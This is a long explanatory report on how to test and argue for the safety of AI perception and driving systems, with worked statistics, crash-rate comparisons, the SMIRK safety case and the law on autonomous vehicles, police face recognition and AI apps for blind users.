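Testers begin by listing what could go wrong and staging each case. The list draws on crash records, the system's known assumptions and *triggering conditions*, which are circumstances, such as low sun, that turn a weakness of the system into hazardous behaviour. Each case needs a pass mark set in advance. For stop signs, Vassilev and colleagues base it on stopping distance, requiring the average confidence of several detectors to reach a threshold while the car still has room to stop.

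Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. Autoware.Universe had only six of the 14 driving skills on their list. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because developers can prepare for hazards they know about, and the list omits hazards its writers did not imagine.

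### Light, weather and distance

In the second stage, testers vary the conditions around each hazard. Six conditions with five settings each give 15,625 combinations, too many to stage on a track. A set of 25 well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings, but it may miss a failure that occurs only when three settings combine, such as fog, low sun and a half-hidden sign.

The results should show how far away the system can reliably detect things, because that determines whether a car can stop in time. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, proposes a way to measure this. Each detection's score is the detector's confidence multiplied by the overlap between its box and the true one, so a confidence of 0.6 and an overlap of 0.8 give 0.48. The *perception characteristics distance* is the greatest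 distance at which the score is likely enough to exceed a chosen level. It accounts for how much the scores vary, because a detector that keeps losing a car at 80 m is less useful than one that detects it consistently.

The researchers drove towards a red saloon and a dummy pedestrian on a Virginia test track with artificial rain. They tested five ready-made detectors and averaged each detector's distance over many choices of level and probability. Three of the five are shown here.

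| Average reliable distance (m) | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night with streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR, car | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO, car | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| GLIP, car | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |
| Deformable DETR, pedestrian | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Grounding DINO, pedestrian | 22.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 10.2 |
| GLIP, pedestrian | 27.4 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 13.6 |

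The best detector of cars on a clear day was the worst on a rainy night, so comparing them only in good weather would mislead a buyer. None of the distances for the pedestrian reaches the 51 m a car needs to stop from 30 mph on a wet road. But these were general-purpose detectors with no extra training for the task, and the averages include very strict thresholds, so the figures do not give the detection range of a real car's system.

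The experiment also shows how hard it is to reproduce weather in a test. It included no tests on a clear night, so its results after sunset can't separate the effect of rain from that of darkness. The paper gives the rainfall as 64 mm an hour in one place and as 20 and 40 mm in another. The dummy wore a plastic poncho to keep it dry, which produced a halo that made the dummy easier to see. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) adds that measurements from one rain gauge are not enough to describe artificial rain, because the rain's intensity and the size and speed of its drops vary along the car's path. Results from a rain track therefore need checking against real rain.

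### Simulation

A simulator can stage thousands of near-collisions without hurting anyone, and its traffic can produce events that nobody scripted. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 simulated drives with Autoware's planning software and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles. Liu, Wang and colleagues found 3.01. Both studies uncovered previously unknown unsafe situations. *TeraSim* put the crash rate at about 2,000 times that of human drivers, while Liu, Wang and colleagues put it at about 1,000 times, but part of that difference arises because the studies used different crash rates for human drivers.

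In the TeraSim drives, the planner received the exact position of every surrounding object, so the drives could reveal bad decisions but not bad recognition. Even a simulator that produces camera images contains only the objects its makers added. Vassilev and colleagues, who used simulated pictures for most of their work, compared their findings with recordings from a real test vehicle. A buyer should ask whether the supplier's simulator tests the recognition software, and whether failures on real roads recur when the supplier simulates the same situations.

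### Changing one thing on a familiar route

A simulated test can also measure what a driving model has memorised instead of how well it drives. Researchers often train and test models on the same kinds of scenario in CARLA, a free simulator. To find out how much this matters, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short routes for *Fail2Drive*. One route in each pair uses a standard CARLA scenario or ordinary driving. The other has the same location and traffic but includes one of 17 types of change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, a car parked at an odd angle or a construction site without its warning sign.

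All seven trained models did worse on the changed routes, and their success rates fell by an average of 22.8% of the original values. These are the four strongest, plus a rule-based driver:

| Routes completed successfully (%) | Familiar | Changed | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo (one camera, vision-language model) | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6 |
| TransFuser++ (camera and lidar) | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2 |
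| HiP-AD (six cameras) | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8 |
| PlanT 2.0 (exact object positions from the simulator) | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8 |
| Rule-based driver (same information as PlanT 2.0) | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8 |

The rule-based driver's results show that the changed routes are drivable, but not that written rules work better in unexpected situations, because the researchers had extended the driver's rules to cover these scenarios.

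Some scenarios caused much larger failures than the average. In one, a wall blocks the road. The wall has a full-size picture of a road on it in four cases out of five and is plain brick in the other. All four strong models scored about 100 without the wall and 0 with it. The picture can't be the whole explanation, since a score of 0 means that they also failed at the plain brick wall, and TransFuser++ had lidar, which measures distance directly.

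PlanT 2.0 gives the clearest evidence of memorisation because it receives the positions of objects and doesn't have to recognise them. When the researchers removed the traffic cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, its score fell from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to steer round cones rather than whatever blocks the lane. For the same reason, it swerved to avoid a mailbox that was not in its way.

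The models did better when the right response stayed the same and only the appearance changed. The four models' average score fell by 7.2% on routes where they had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, and by 53.6% on routes that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road or following pedestrians at walking pace.

In *Mowing Down Simulated Elephants Could Help Self-Driving Cars Prepare For the Chaos*, Landymore quotes Geiger as saying that "what looks like strong benchmark performance may just be strong memorization". Fail2Drive supports that for these research models, but it does not measure commercial robotaxis, and Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that success in CARLA would not be enough to show safety on real roads. Fail2Drive's routes are also public now. The rules forbid training on them, but a buyer who wants the same kind of evidence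 about a product should have somebody else design the changes and keep them secret until the test.

### Supervised trials and the rule of three

Field trials expose the system to real light, dirt and people. A safety driver makes them less dangerous, but once the driver takes over, nobody knows what the car would have done. Developers usually estimate this by simulating the next few seconds.

The rule of three, which limits the failure rate after a test without failures, comes from a short calculation. If each trip has a chance *p* of failure and the trips are independent, the chance of *n* trips without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5%:

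(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. Even if each trip had been a fair test, that record could not have ruled out a death rate of about one in 17,000 trips.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016), published by the research organisation RAND. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the bound after one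 failure is about 4.7 ÷ *n*.

A large fleet can drive 275 million miles much sooner, but its software changes along the way. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day at 20 mph, would take about 15 months. If the software is updated every month, each version drives only 18 million miles. Even if nobody dies in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate is about 17 per 100 million miles, 15 times the human rate.

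The earlier miles still have some value, since most of the car's behaviour probably carries over. But a maker that counts them has to show that the change could not have made anything worse. For example, miles driven before Waymo's August 2025 release provide very little evidence about the school bus fault that appeared with it.

The bound also assumes that somebody notices every failure and that the trips resemble future use, so trips without a failure in sunny Phoenix don't show how well a system will work in fog.

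### How often something new appears

Once a system is in use, its operator can count the kinds of event that it has met only once. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses that count to predict how often something new will appear:

new kinds per hour ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ hours observed

This is because a kind of event that happens *r* times an hour on average has a chance of *e*^(−*rT*) of staying unseen for *T* hours, so it adds *r* × *e*^(−*rT*) to the expected rate of new kinds. Its chance of appearing exactly once in those hours is *rT* × *e*^(−*rT*), which is *T* times that contribution. Adding up these chances over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen exactly once, and dividing by *T* gives the expected rate of new kinds. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist.

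If an operator has seen 12 kinds of event once each in 60,000 hours, about one hour in 5,000 will bring a new kind of event. A fleet that drives 30,000 hours a day would meet about six new kinds a day at first. Because 12 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from three to ten a day.

The estimate assumes that future hours resemble past ones, so it is too low for a fleet entering a new city or its first winter. It also assumes that events are independent, but one storm can cause several at once. Staff have to decide what counts as a "kind" before they start counting. If they record a fallen sofa and a fallen mattress separately, they will get more one-off kinds than if they record both as "large object in lane". The most serious problem is that the log may omit events the car never noticed.

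The rate of new kinds should fall as experience grows, but how fast depends on how many rare kinds there are. Here are two imaginary cities with the same overall rate of unusual events:

| | City with 10 kinds | City with 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs | Once in 10,000 hours | Once in 100 million hours |
| Some unusual event occurs | Once in 1,000 hours | Once in 1,000 hours |
| An event of a kind not seen before, after a million hours | Practically never | Once in about 1,010 hours |

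In the second city, engineers who perfectly fixed every kind of event they had seen in a million hours would remove only 1% of the problem. Koopman argues that real traffic is like this, with so many kinds of rare event that their combined risk matters. He compares training data with a million lottery tickets, which probably include neither the grand prize nor a million-dollar prize, the outcomes people care about most. The list of rare events also keeps growing, with local customs, road closures for races and the first day of school.

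Koopman asks whether makers can deal with enough rare events for people to accept the remaining risk, not whether they can find every one in advance. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. This is an expert's judgement, as his article gives no measured distribution to support it. Operators could test it by publishing how the number of kinds of event seen only once changes as their mileage grows.

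A new kind of event is not always dangerous, either. A car that reliably brakes for any solid object can handle thousands of kinds of object with one response. Koopman's argument is strongest where the right response depends on what a scene means, as with a flooded road or an officer directing traffic.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

The latest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, by Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues (2025). It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. According to Human Progress, the rate of crashes with reported injuries was lower than for human drivers by 96% at intersections, 92% in crashes involving pedestrians and 82% in those involving cyclists.

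An independent study, not yet peer-reviewed, also favours Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which studies crashes for American insurers. They counted crashes of a kind that people would normally report to the police. According to Collision Repair Mag, Waymo's cars had 64 in almost 50 million driverless miles, while human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles. That is about 1.3 crashes per million miles against 4.1, or 68% fewer. Because the Waymo figure rests on only 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between roughly 60% and 76%.

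Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo's cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have had about two crashes in that distance at the overall rate, so we can learn almost nothing from the Austin figure.

Critics can reasonably raise several objections:

- **The researchers had to judge which crashes count.** Companies must report minor scrapes that a person would not. Of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from all companies, the researchers kept 22%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. The companies also write the descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort such descriptions and found that 18% of crashes in which an airbag had opened looked too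 minor to report, because the text didn't mention the airbag. Still, Waymo would need about 140 more countable crashes to reach the human rate.
- **Many robotaxis are empty.** An empty car has nobody inside to injure. Jang found injuries in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones. Among occupied driverless cars the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Fewer people hurt is a real benefit, but part of it doesn't come from better driving.
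- **The average human driver is a low standard.** The human figures include people who were drunk, drowsy or distracted. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human safety bar "way too low" in its headline.
- **The driving was limited.** The IIHS comparison left out freeways, where Waymo later had its construction-zone failures, and the crashes date from 2021 to 2024, before much of the current software.

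The study is also far too small to compare fatal crashes. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about 0.5 deaths in 50 million miles. Waymo now claims 82% fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That is much more driving, but the analysis is the company's own, and the miles cover many versions of the software.

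There is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on the city streets where they have operated. This evidence does not cover other companies, because only Waymo published enough mileage to calculate a crash rate.

### A good average and a repeated failure

Suppose a robotaxi has 1.28 crashes per million miles overall and human drivers have 4.06. The robotaxi then starts to crash ten times as often as people do in one kind of scene, which makes up a thousandth of its mileage. Over 50 million miles, that adds only about two crashes, and the robotaxi's overall crash rate goes from 68% below the human rate to 67% below it. Someone who reads only the average would not notice, although everyone who meets the car in that scene faces ten times the risk they would face from a human driver.

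The school bus violations in Austin did not affect the crash average, because nobody crashed. But every car runs the same software and will repeat the mistake until somebody corrects it. Koopman warns that a fleet cannot keep relying on luck as it grows.

Lighting can produce the same pattern. Jang cites a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) of 2,100 accidents involving automated and driver-assisted vehicles. Accidents were less likely than with human drivers in most matched situations, but 5.25 times as frequent at dawn or dusk. Because the study mixes vehicle types, that figure is hard to apply to any one product, but it is a good reason to ask for results by time of day.

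The rule of three applies to each kind of scene separately. A company needs about 3,000 representative encounters without a violation to support a claim that its cars illegally pass fewer than one school bus in 1,000, and fifty million miles on other streets do not count towards those 3,000 encounters.

### A fair test of face searches

Face search needs to be tested in the same stages, with probe images in place of roads. The listed hazards include masks, side views, twins and people who are not in the gallery. Testers can then vary the light, camera height and distance systematically. For the field trial, they should film volunteers with the cameras a police force uses, and include the poor copies that officers submit, such as phone photographs of a screen.

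Testers should search for each probe image twice, once with the volunteer's photograph in the gallery and once without it, as in the National Physical Laboratory's tests. Reviewers should judge the results of both searches, so that the test covers the reviewers as well as the software. The gallery should be as large as the real one, and the force should fix its threshold before it sees any results. The test should also cover what detectives do after the software returns a candidate, because their decision to seek an arrest matters more than the ranking.

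The number of people matters more than the number of pictures. The National Physical Laboratory's tests included 60 Black women. Even if the software had falsely matched none of them, the upper bound on the share of Black women it would falsely match would have been 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. Lowering that bound to 1% for each of six groups would require testing 300 people per group, or 1,800 in all, with no false matches.

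To monitor face recognition in use, a police force needs to record every search, including unsuccessful ones, and what later evidence showed about the candidate. It should also record unusual probe images, such as the photograph on a fake ID in the North Dakota case, so that it can estimate how often new kinds of unusual image will appear.

### A fair test of apps for blind users

Blind people should test the aids by taking their own photographs in their own homes and asking their own questions, because sighted staff will aim the camera too well and ask about things they can see. The testers should include beginners as well as experienced users. For each kind of task, evaluators should count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately, and include questions that can't be answered from the photograph.

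Pairs are useful here too. For example, a tester can give an app two photographs of the same medicine box, one that shows the dose and one that doesn't. If the app gives the right dose both times, it has guessed at least once, but an ordinary accuracy score would count both answers as correct.

Showing that an app reads doses reliably takes a large sample. By the rule of three, an app that reads 300 different labels without a mistake could still misread 1 in 100, which would give someone who checks three labels a day about eleven wrong doses a year. Three hundred photographs of the same ten boxes are weaker evidence, because those boxes may be easy to read.

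The maker should repeat the test whenever the model behind the app changes, which may happen without the user knowing. It should keep part of the test set private, since published photographs can end up in the next model's training data. Complaints miss the errors that users never discover, but sighted reviewers can look for these by checking a random sample of users' photographs and the app's answers, with the users' permission. Users are least likely to share their most private documents, so the sample will leave these out, and the maker needs to test the app on invented bank statements and letters as well.

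## Building the safety case and meeting the law

A manufacturer with thousands of test results still has to explain why they show that its product is acceptably safe. It does this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*). The method is well developed for road vehicles, where standards also cover harm that occurs when every part works as designed.

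### Harm with nothing broken

If a car hits a pedestrian because its software failed to detect her, the camera cable may have come loose, low sun may have washed out the picture, or the training set may have contained nobody in a raincoat. In the last two cases, a mechanic who inspected the car afterwards would find nothing to repair.

Three documents from ISO, the international standards body, divide up these causes:

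- **ISO 26262** covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as the loose cable or a programming error. It assumes that the car would be safe if everything worked as intended.
- **ISO 21448** covers weaknesses in the intended function itself, when the specification omits something or the system doesn't perform well enough.
- **ISO/PAS 8800** adapts both to AI, with guidance on training data, testing and monitoring in use.

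ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also covers misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention. It covers remote assistance too, so it addresses hazards such as the remote assistant's wrong answer that let a Waymo car proceed beside a school bus in Austin. Cyberattacks fall under a different standard.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) states that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each maker therefore has to build a safety argument for its own project. A buyer needs to see that argument, because a claim to follow ISO/PAS 8800 describes the company's process and doesn't include how often its system misses pedestrians.

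A component with a low rating under ISO 26262 can still be dangerous. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could keep control. The mildest combinations are rated QM, which means they need only ordinary quality management. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), who work for the chipmaker Qualcomm, give an example in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. A feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but the software mistakes a nearby road for the motorway and offers the feature there, and the driver accepts. They rate this hazard QM because the situation is rare and drivers can normally regain control. But the injuries could be severe, so ISO 21448 still requires the maker to assess the remaining risk.

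Their figures also show that a component's error rate is not enough to establish that a car is safe. They suggest a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres, and allow the location software one wrong classification every ten hours. At 100 km/h, that is 1,000 errors per million kilometres, so the car meets the target only if at most one of them causes an undesired event. The maker needs separate evidence to show this. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues write in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report on a 2024 meeting of specialists, that safety is a property of the whole system, so nobody can measure it for a neural network alone. They add that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on how much remaining risk is acceptable.

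### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. The examples here are for an imaginary car.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in daylight, and the car stops in every test | Area 2: low sun hides pedestrians, as tests have shown |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a horse-drawn carriage, never tested, which the car would avoid | Area 3: a pedestrian in a costume, never tested, whom the car would hit |

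Developers first try to find unknown hazards through varied tests, simulation and monitoring on the road. They then try to make those hazards safe by improving the system, restricting where it operates or handing control to a person, though the person may not react in time. ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a summary by an association for automotive testing standards, describes the goal as evidence that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones.

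A successful search for hazards at first enlarges area 2, the set of known hazardous scenarios. A supplier with a long list of known weaknesses may therefore have looked harder than one with a short list. A buyer should ask how the list has changed and what happened to each entry.

Scenarios can also move from safe to hazardous. Waymo's software release of August 2025 created the school bus fault, so a scenario the company had presumably regarded as safe became an unknown hazard. Nobody can count the scenarios in area 3, but the rate at which new kinds of event appear gives a rough idea of how many remain.

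### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Carmakers rarely publish a whole safety case. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* for SMIRK, an emergency braking system they built with Swedish companies. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They followed AMLAS, a method with six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it in the full system. Even for this very simple system, the method required 34 documents and results.

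The argument begins with the *claim* that SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Radar first looks for an object that the car would hit within four seconds. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a stationary object would be 78 m away at that point. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The claim fails if SMIRK misses a pedestrian or if it brakes for something else, which Borg and colleagues call "ghost braking". They judged a missed pedestrian more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake but can do nothing about a sudden unwanted stop.

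SMIRK's operating conditions are deliberately easy. It drives on a single-lane country road with clear markings, on a clear day with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright.

The *data requirements*, which follow from the claim and the conditions, include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 m, seen from every angle and at speeds from standing still to 15 km/h. The simulator supplied eight human figures, each in 616 scripted scenes, plus 100 scenes with spheres, cubes and other simple shapes. Three of the eight figures (two men and a woman) were used for development, two for internal tests and three for the final verification. Borg and colleagues checked the balance of the whole collection against Swedish accident figures, and children make up 12.5% of it, close to their 12% share of deadly accidents. But the development pictures contain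 no children, so the check is weak evidence about the balance of the data the network learned from.

The test evidence comes from engineers at another company, who ran the detector on 208,884 pictures that its developers had not used. The pictures show a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. The detector generalised well to them. It found the child in 99.4% of the pictures taken within 80 m, although its training data included no children.

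Finally, the system has a *run-time monitor*, a second network that compresses the picture of the detected object by about 97% and then tries to rebuild it. It was trained on the development pictures, so it should rebuild familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. The measure is

error = average of (original pixel − rebuilt pixel)²

If the error exceeds 0.004, the monitor rejects the object and SMIRK does not brake. The monitor ignores anything closer than 10 m, where it proved unreliable.

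| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The first two rows divide by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so they don't add up to 100%.)

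The detector alone fails the third requirement, but the system meets all four with the monitor. Borg and colleagues conclude that the evidence is sufficient.

### The weakest link

The monitor is the weakest link, because it makes SMIRK ignore real people. Within 80 m it removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 missed pedestrians. The test pictures contain far more pedestrians than shapes, so the ratio would be different on a real road. The way the extra misses are distributed is more worrying:

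| Figure in the verification pictures | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Most of the child's misses were more than 80 m away, outside the conditions SMIRK has to handle. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 (92%) of the 2,762 extra misses, all of which happened within 50 m. Each figure followed the same scripts, so he should appear in about a third of the 92,592 pictures taken at that range, or roughly 30,900. That puts his miss rate at about 8%, above the 7% limit. The average for all three figures is within the limit, so it doesn't show this problem. Borg and colleagues checked the child separately, as the most troublesome case, but not the construction worker.

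This is probably because his clothes look different from those of the three figures in the development pictures. Koopman's team found a similar problem with people in bright yellow clothing. In SMIRK's case, the detector recognised the man, but the monitor rejected the detection.

SMIRK makes this worse by treating an unfamiliar object on a collision course as harmless, much as Uber's software in Tempe treated an unknown object as stationary. Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it in every later frame. The designers did this to prevent ghost braking, and they assumed that other systems in the car would handle animals and obstacles. But SMIRK can only brake fully or not at all, so it cannot slow down gently while it gathers more evidence.

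An assessor should raise other doubts too:

- **One limit has two values.** The written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of five-frame sequences, but the results use a limit of 3%. The system scored 2.3%, so it passes one version and fails the other.
- **The 93% target came from an example in AMLAS.** Borg and colleagues checked that it worked for SMIRK, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries.
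- **The tests of the whole system were few.** SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, but the construction worker appeared in only four of them.
- **One crash needs explaining.** A pedestrian 20 m away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit her at 15.99 m/s. They would have met after about a second, long enough for hard braking to make a clear difference. The paper reports that SMIRK braked, but not why the car hardly slowed.

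AMLAS might not catch all of this. It covers the machine-learning component and assumes that the component's safety requirements are correct. The safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify those requirements, including the assumption that the driver will brake when SMIRK doesn't.

### Arguing for a decision already made

UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle, including its maintenance and the people who support it. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the argument must address, and requires an independent assessment. It sets no maximum crash rate. Makers must also choose *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim still holds in use. For SMIRK, one could be the share of pedestrians it misses, by type of clothing. If it missed construction workers much more often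 than others, the claim that it detects pedestrians equally well whatever they wear would be false, even if nobody had been hurt.

A safety case can become a way to defend a decision that managers have already made. The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had left about 40% of the hazards open and had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues more broadly that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't.

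Makers of self-driving cars face the same temptation. Troubitsyna and colleagues discuss companies that build confidence by adding up miles without a crash. A single crash ends the record, and the maker may then argue that it was extremely rare, someone else's fault or impossible with the next version of the software. Any of these may be true, but if the company can always find such a reason, no evidence could refute its claim that the car is safe.

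Supporters of safety cases can reply that a written argument is easier to attack than an unwritten one. SMIRK supports this point, because anyone can find the construction worker in its published tables. The defence is much weaker when only the maker and a paid assessor have read the safety case. A buyer should ask what the pass marks are, when the maker set them, and what results would make it withdraw the product. It also helps to pay somebody to argue that the system is unsafe.

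### Vehicles: approval before or recall after

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none includes a test of whether a driverless car recognises a stopped school bus. A rule that NHTSA finalised in 2024 does set day and night tests of automatic braking for pedestrians, and carmakers must comply by September 2029. States can also require their own permits, as California does.

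Most federal scrutiny comes after vehicles are deployed. A maker that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it to NHTSA, and it must repair the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and demand data, as it has with Tesla. This system lets companies deploy quickly and correct a whole fleet with one software update, but the public may learn about a weakness only after it has appeared on the road.

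Many other countries, including those of the EU, follow UN vehicle regulations, which require an authority to approve each type of vehicle before sale. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways. The authority tests the car, examines the maker's safety analysis and audits how the company manages safety. The car must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The UN's vehicle forum has since drafted a wider regulation for automated driving, which requires a safety case and continued reports on how the vehicles perform in use.

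Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires vehicles to be authorised before they can drive themselves on the road. The government must set safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver's record. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a person in the driving seat is generally not liable for the driving while the vehicle drives itself. Withholding safety information from the authorities can be a crime. The government has planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, so it has no long record yet.

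Requiring approval before sale changes who has to act when the evidence is limited, though it doesn't remove the problem of unknown hazards. In Britain the maker has to wait for permission, while in the United States it can usually put its vehicles on the road unless a state stops it.

### Policing: rules for each search

The EU's AI Act regulates live face recognition mainly by limiting its purpose. Since February 2025, the Act has banned police from using the technology in public places except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing such use. Police then need permission from a judge or an independent authority for each operation, though in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. The Act also bans face databases built by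 indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV.

Retrospective searches are legal but count as "high-risk", which brings duties on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. One of them requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police. If both people are looking at the same lookalike, their mistakes won't be independent, so the second confirmation will help less than it appears to. A better check would use a different kind of evidence, such as where the person was at the time.

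Britain has no law specifically on police face recognition, so forces rely on general police powers and on data protection, human rights and equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully. Officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. The ruling makes a force that buys the software responsible for that check, even if the vendor keeps the details secret. In December 2025 the government began a consultation on a dedicated legal framework, including when police may use the technology and who should oversee them.

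Detroit's rules on face searches came from a lawsuit over the arrest of Robert Williams in 2020, after software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Under the 2024 settlement, police may not arrest someone solely because of a face search, or solely because a witness picked that person from a line-up held directly after one. They need independent, reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before they can hold such a line-up. The settlement also requires training and a review of earlier cases in which a face search helped to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the settlement for four years.

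These rules address the mistake in the Dillon case more directly than a higher threshold would. Dillon says police had no independent evidence against him when they showed his photograph to the restaurant manager. The Detroit rule would have required them to find some first, and the number-plate search and order records might then have counted in his favour.

Only a record of how each lead ended would show whether such rules work. A fall in the number of searches would not be enough, because officers might have dropped weak cases or asked another agency to search on their behalf.

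### Apps for blind users: the maker's stated purpose

No single law covers an app that describes pictures to blind people. Whether it is a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. The EU's definition includes products intended to compensate for a disability, so an app sold specifically as an aid for blindness might qualify, while a general chatbot that can also read medicine labels normally would not. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration puts electronic aids that turn images into sound or touch for people with impaired vision in its lowest-risk class, and they generally don't need its clearance before sale. Classing an app as a medical device would therefore not guarantee that anyone outside the company had measured how well it reads doses.

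Under the EU's AI Act, most apps that describe scenes to blind people only have to make clear that the user is dealing with AI. Separate rules apply to the company that supplies the underlying model. Describing scenes is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Medical devices that contain AI can be high-risk, but only if an outside body has to assess them, and the simplest devices don't need that. The duties for high-risk devices now start on 2 August 2028.

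Consumer law covers more products but usually applies after something has gone wrong. EU law requires consumer products to be safe in reasonably foreseeable use. Its new liability rules cover products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and they treat software as a product. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against false claims. In 2025 it required accessiBe to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website accessible to disabled people.

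Makers try to limit their responsibility with warnings. According to OpenAI's 2023 safety document for GPT-4V, Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on Be My AI for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. The warning accurately reflected the technology's limits at the time, but it ruled out many of the tasks for which blind users most need a correct answer.

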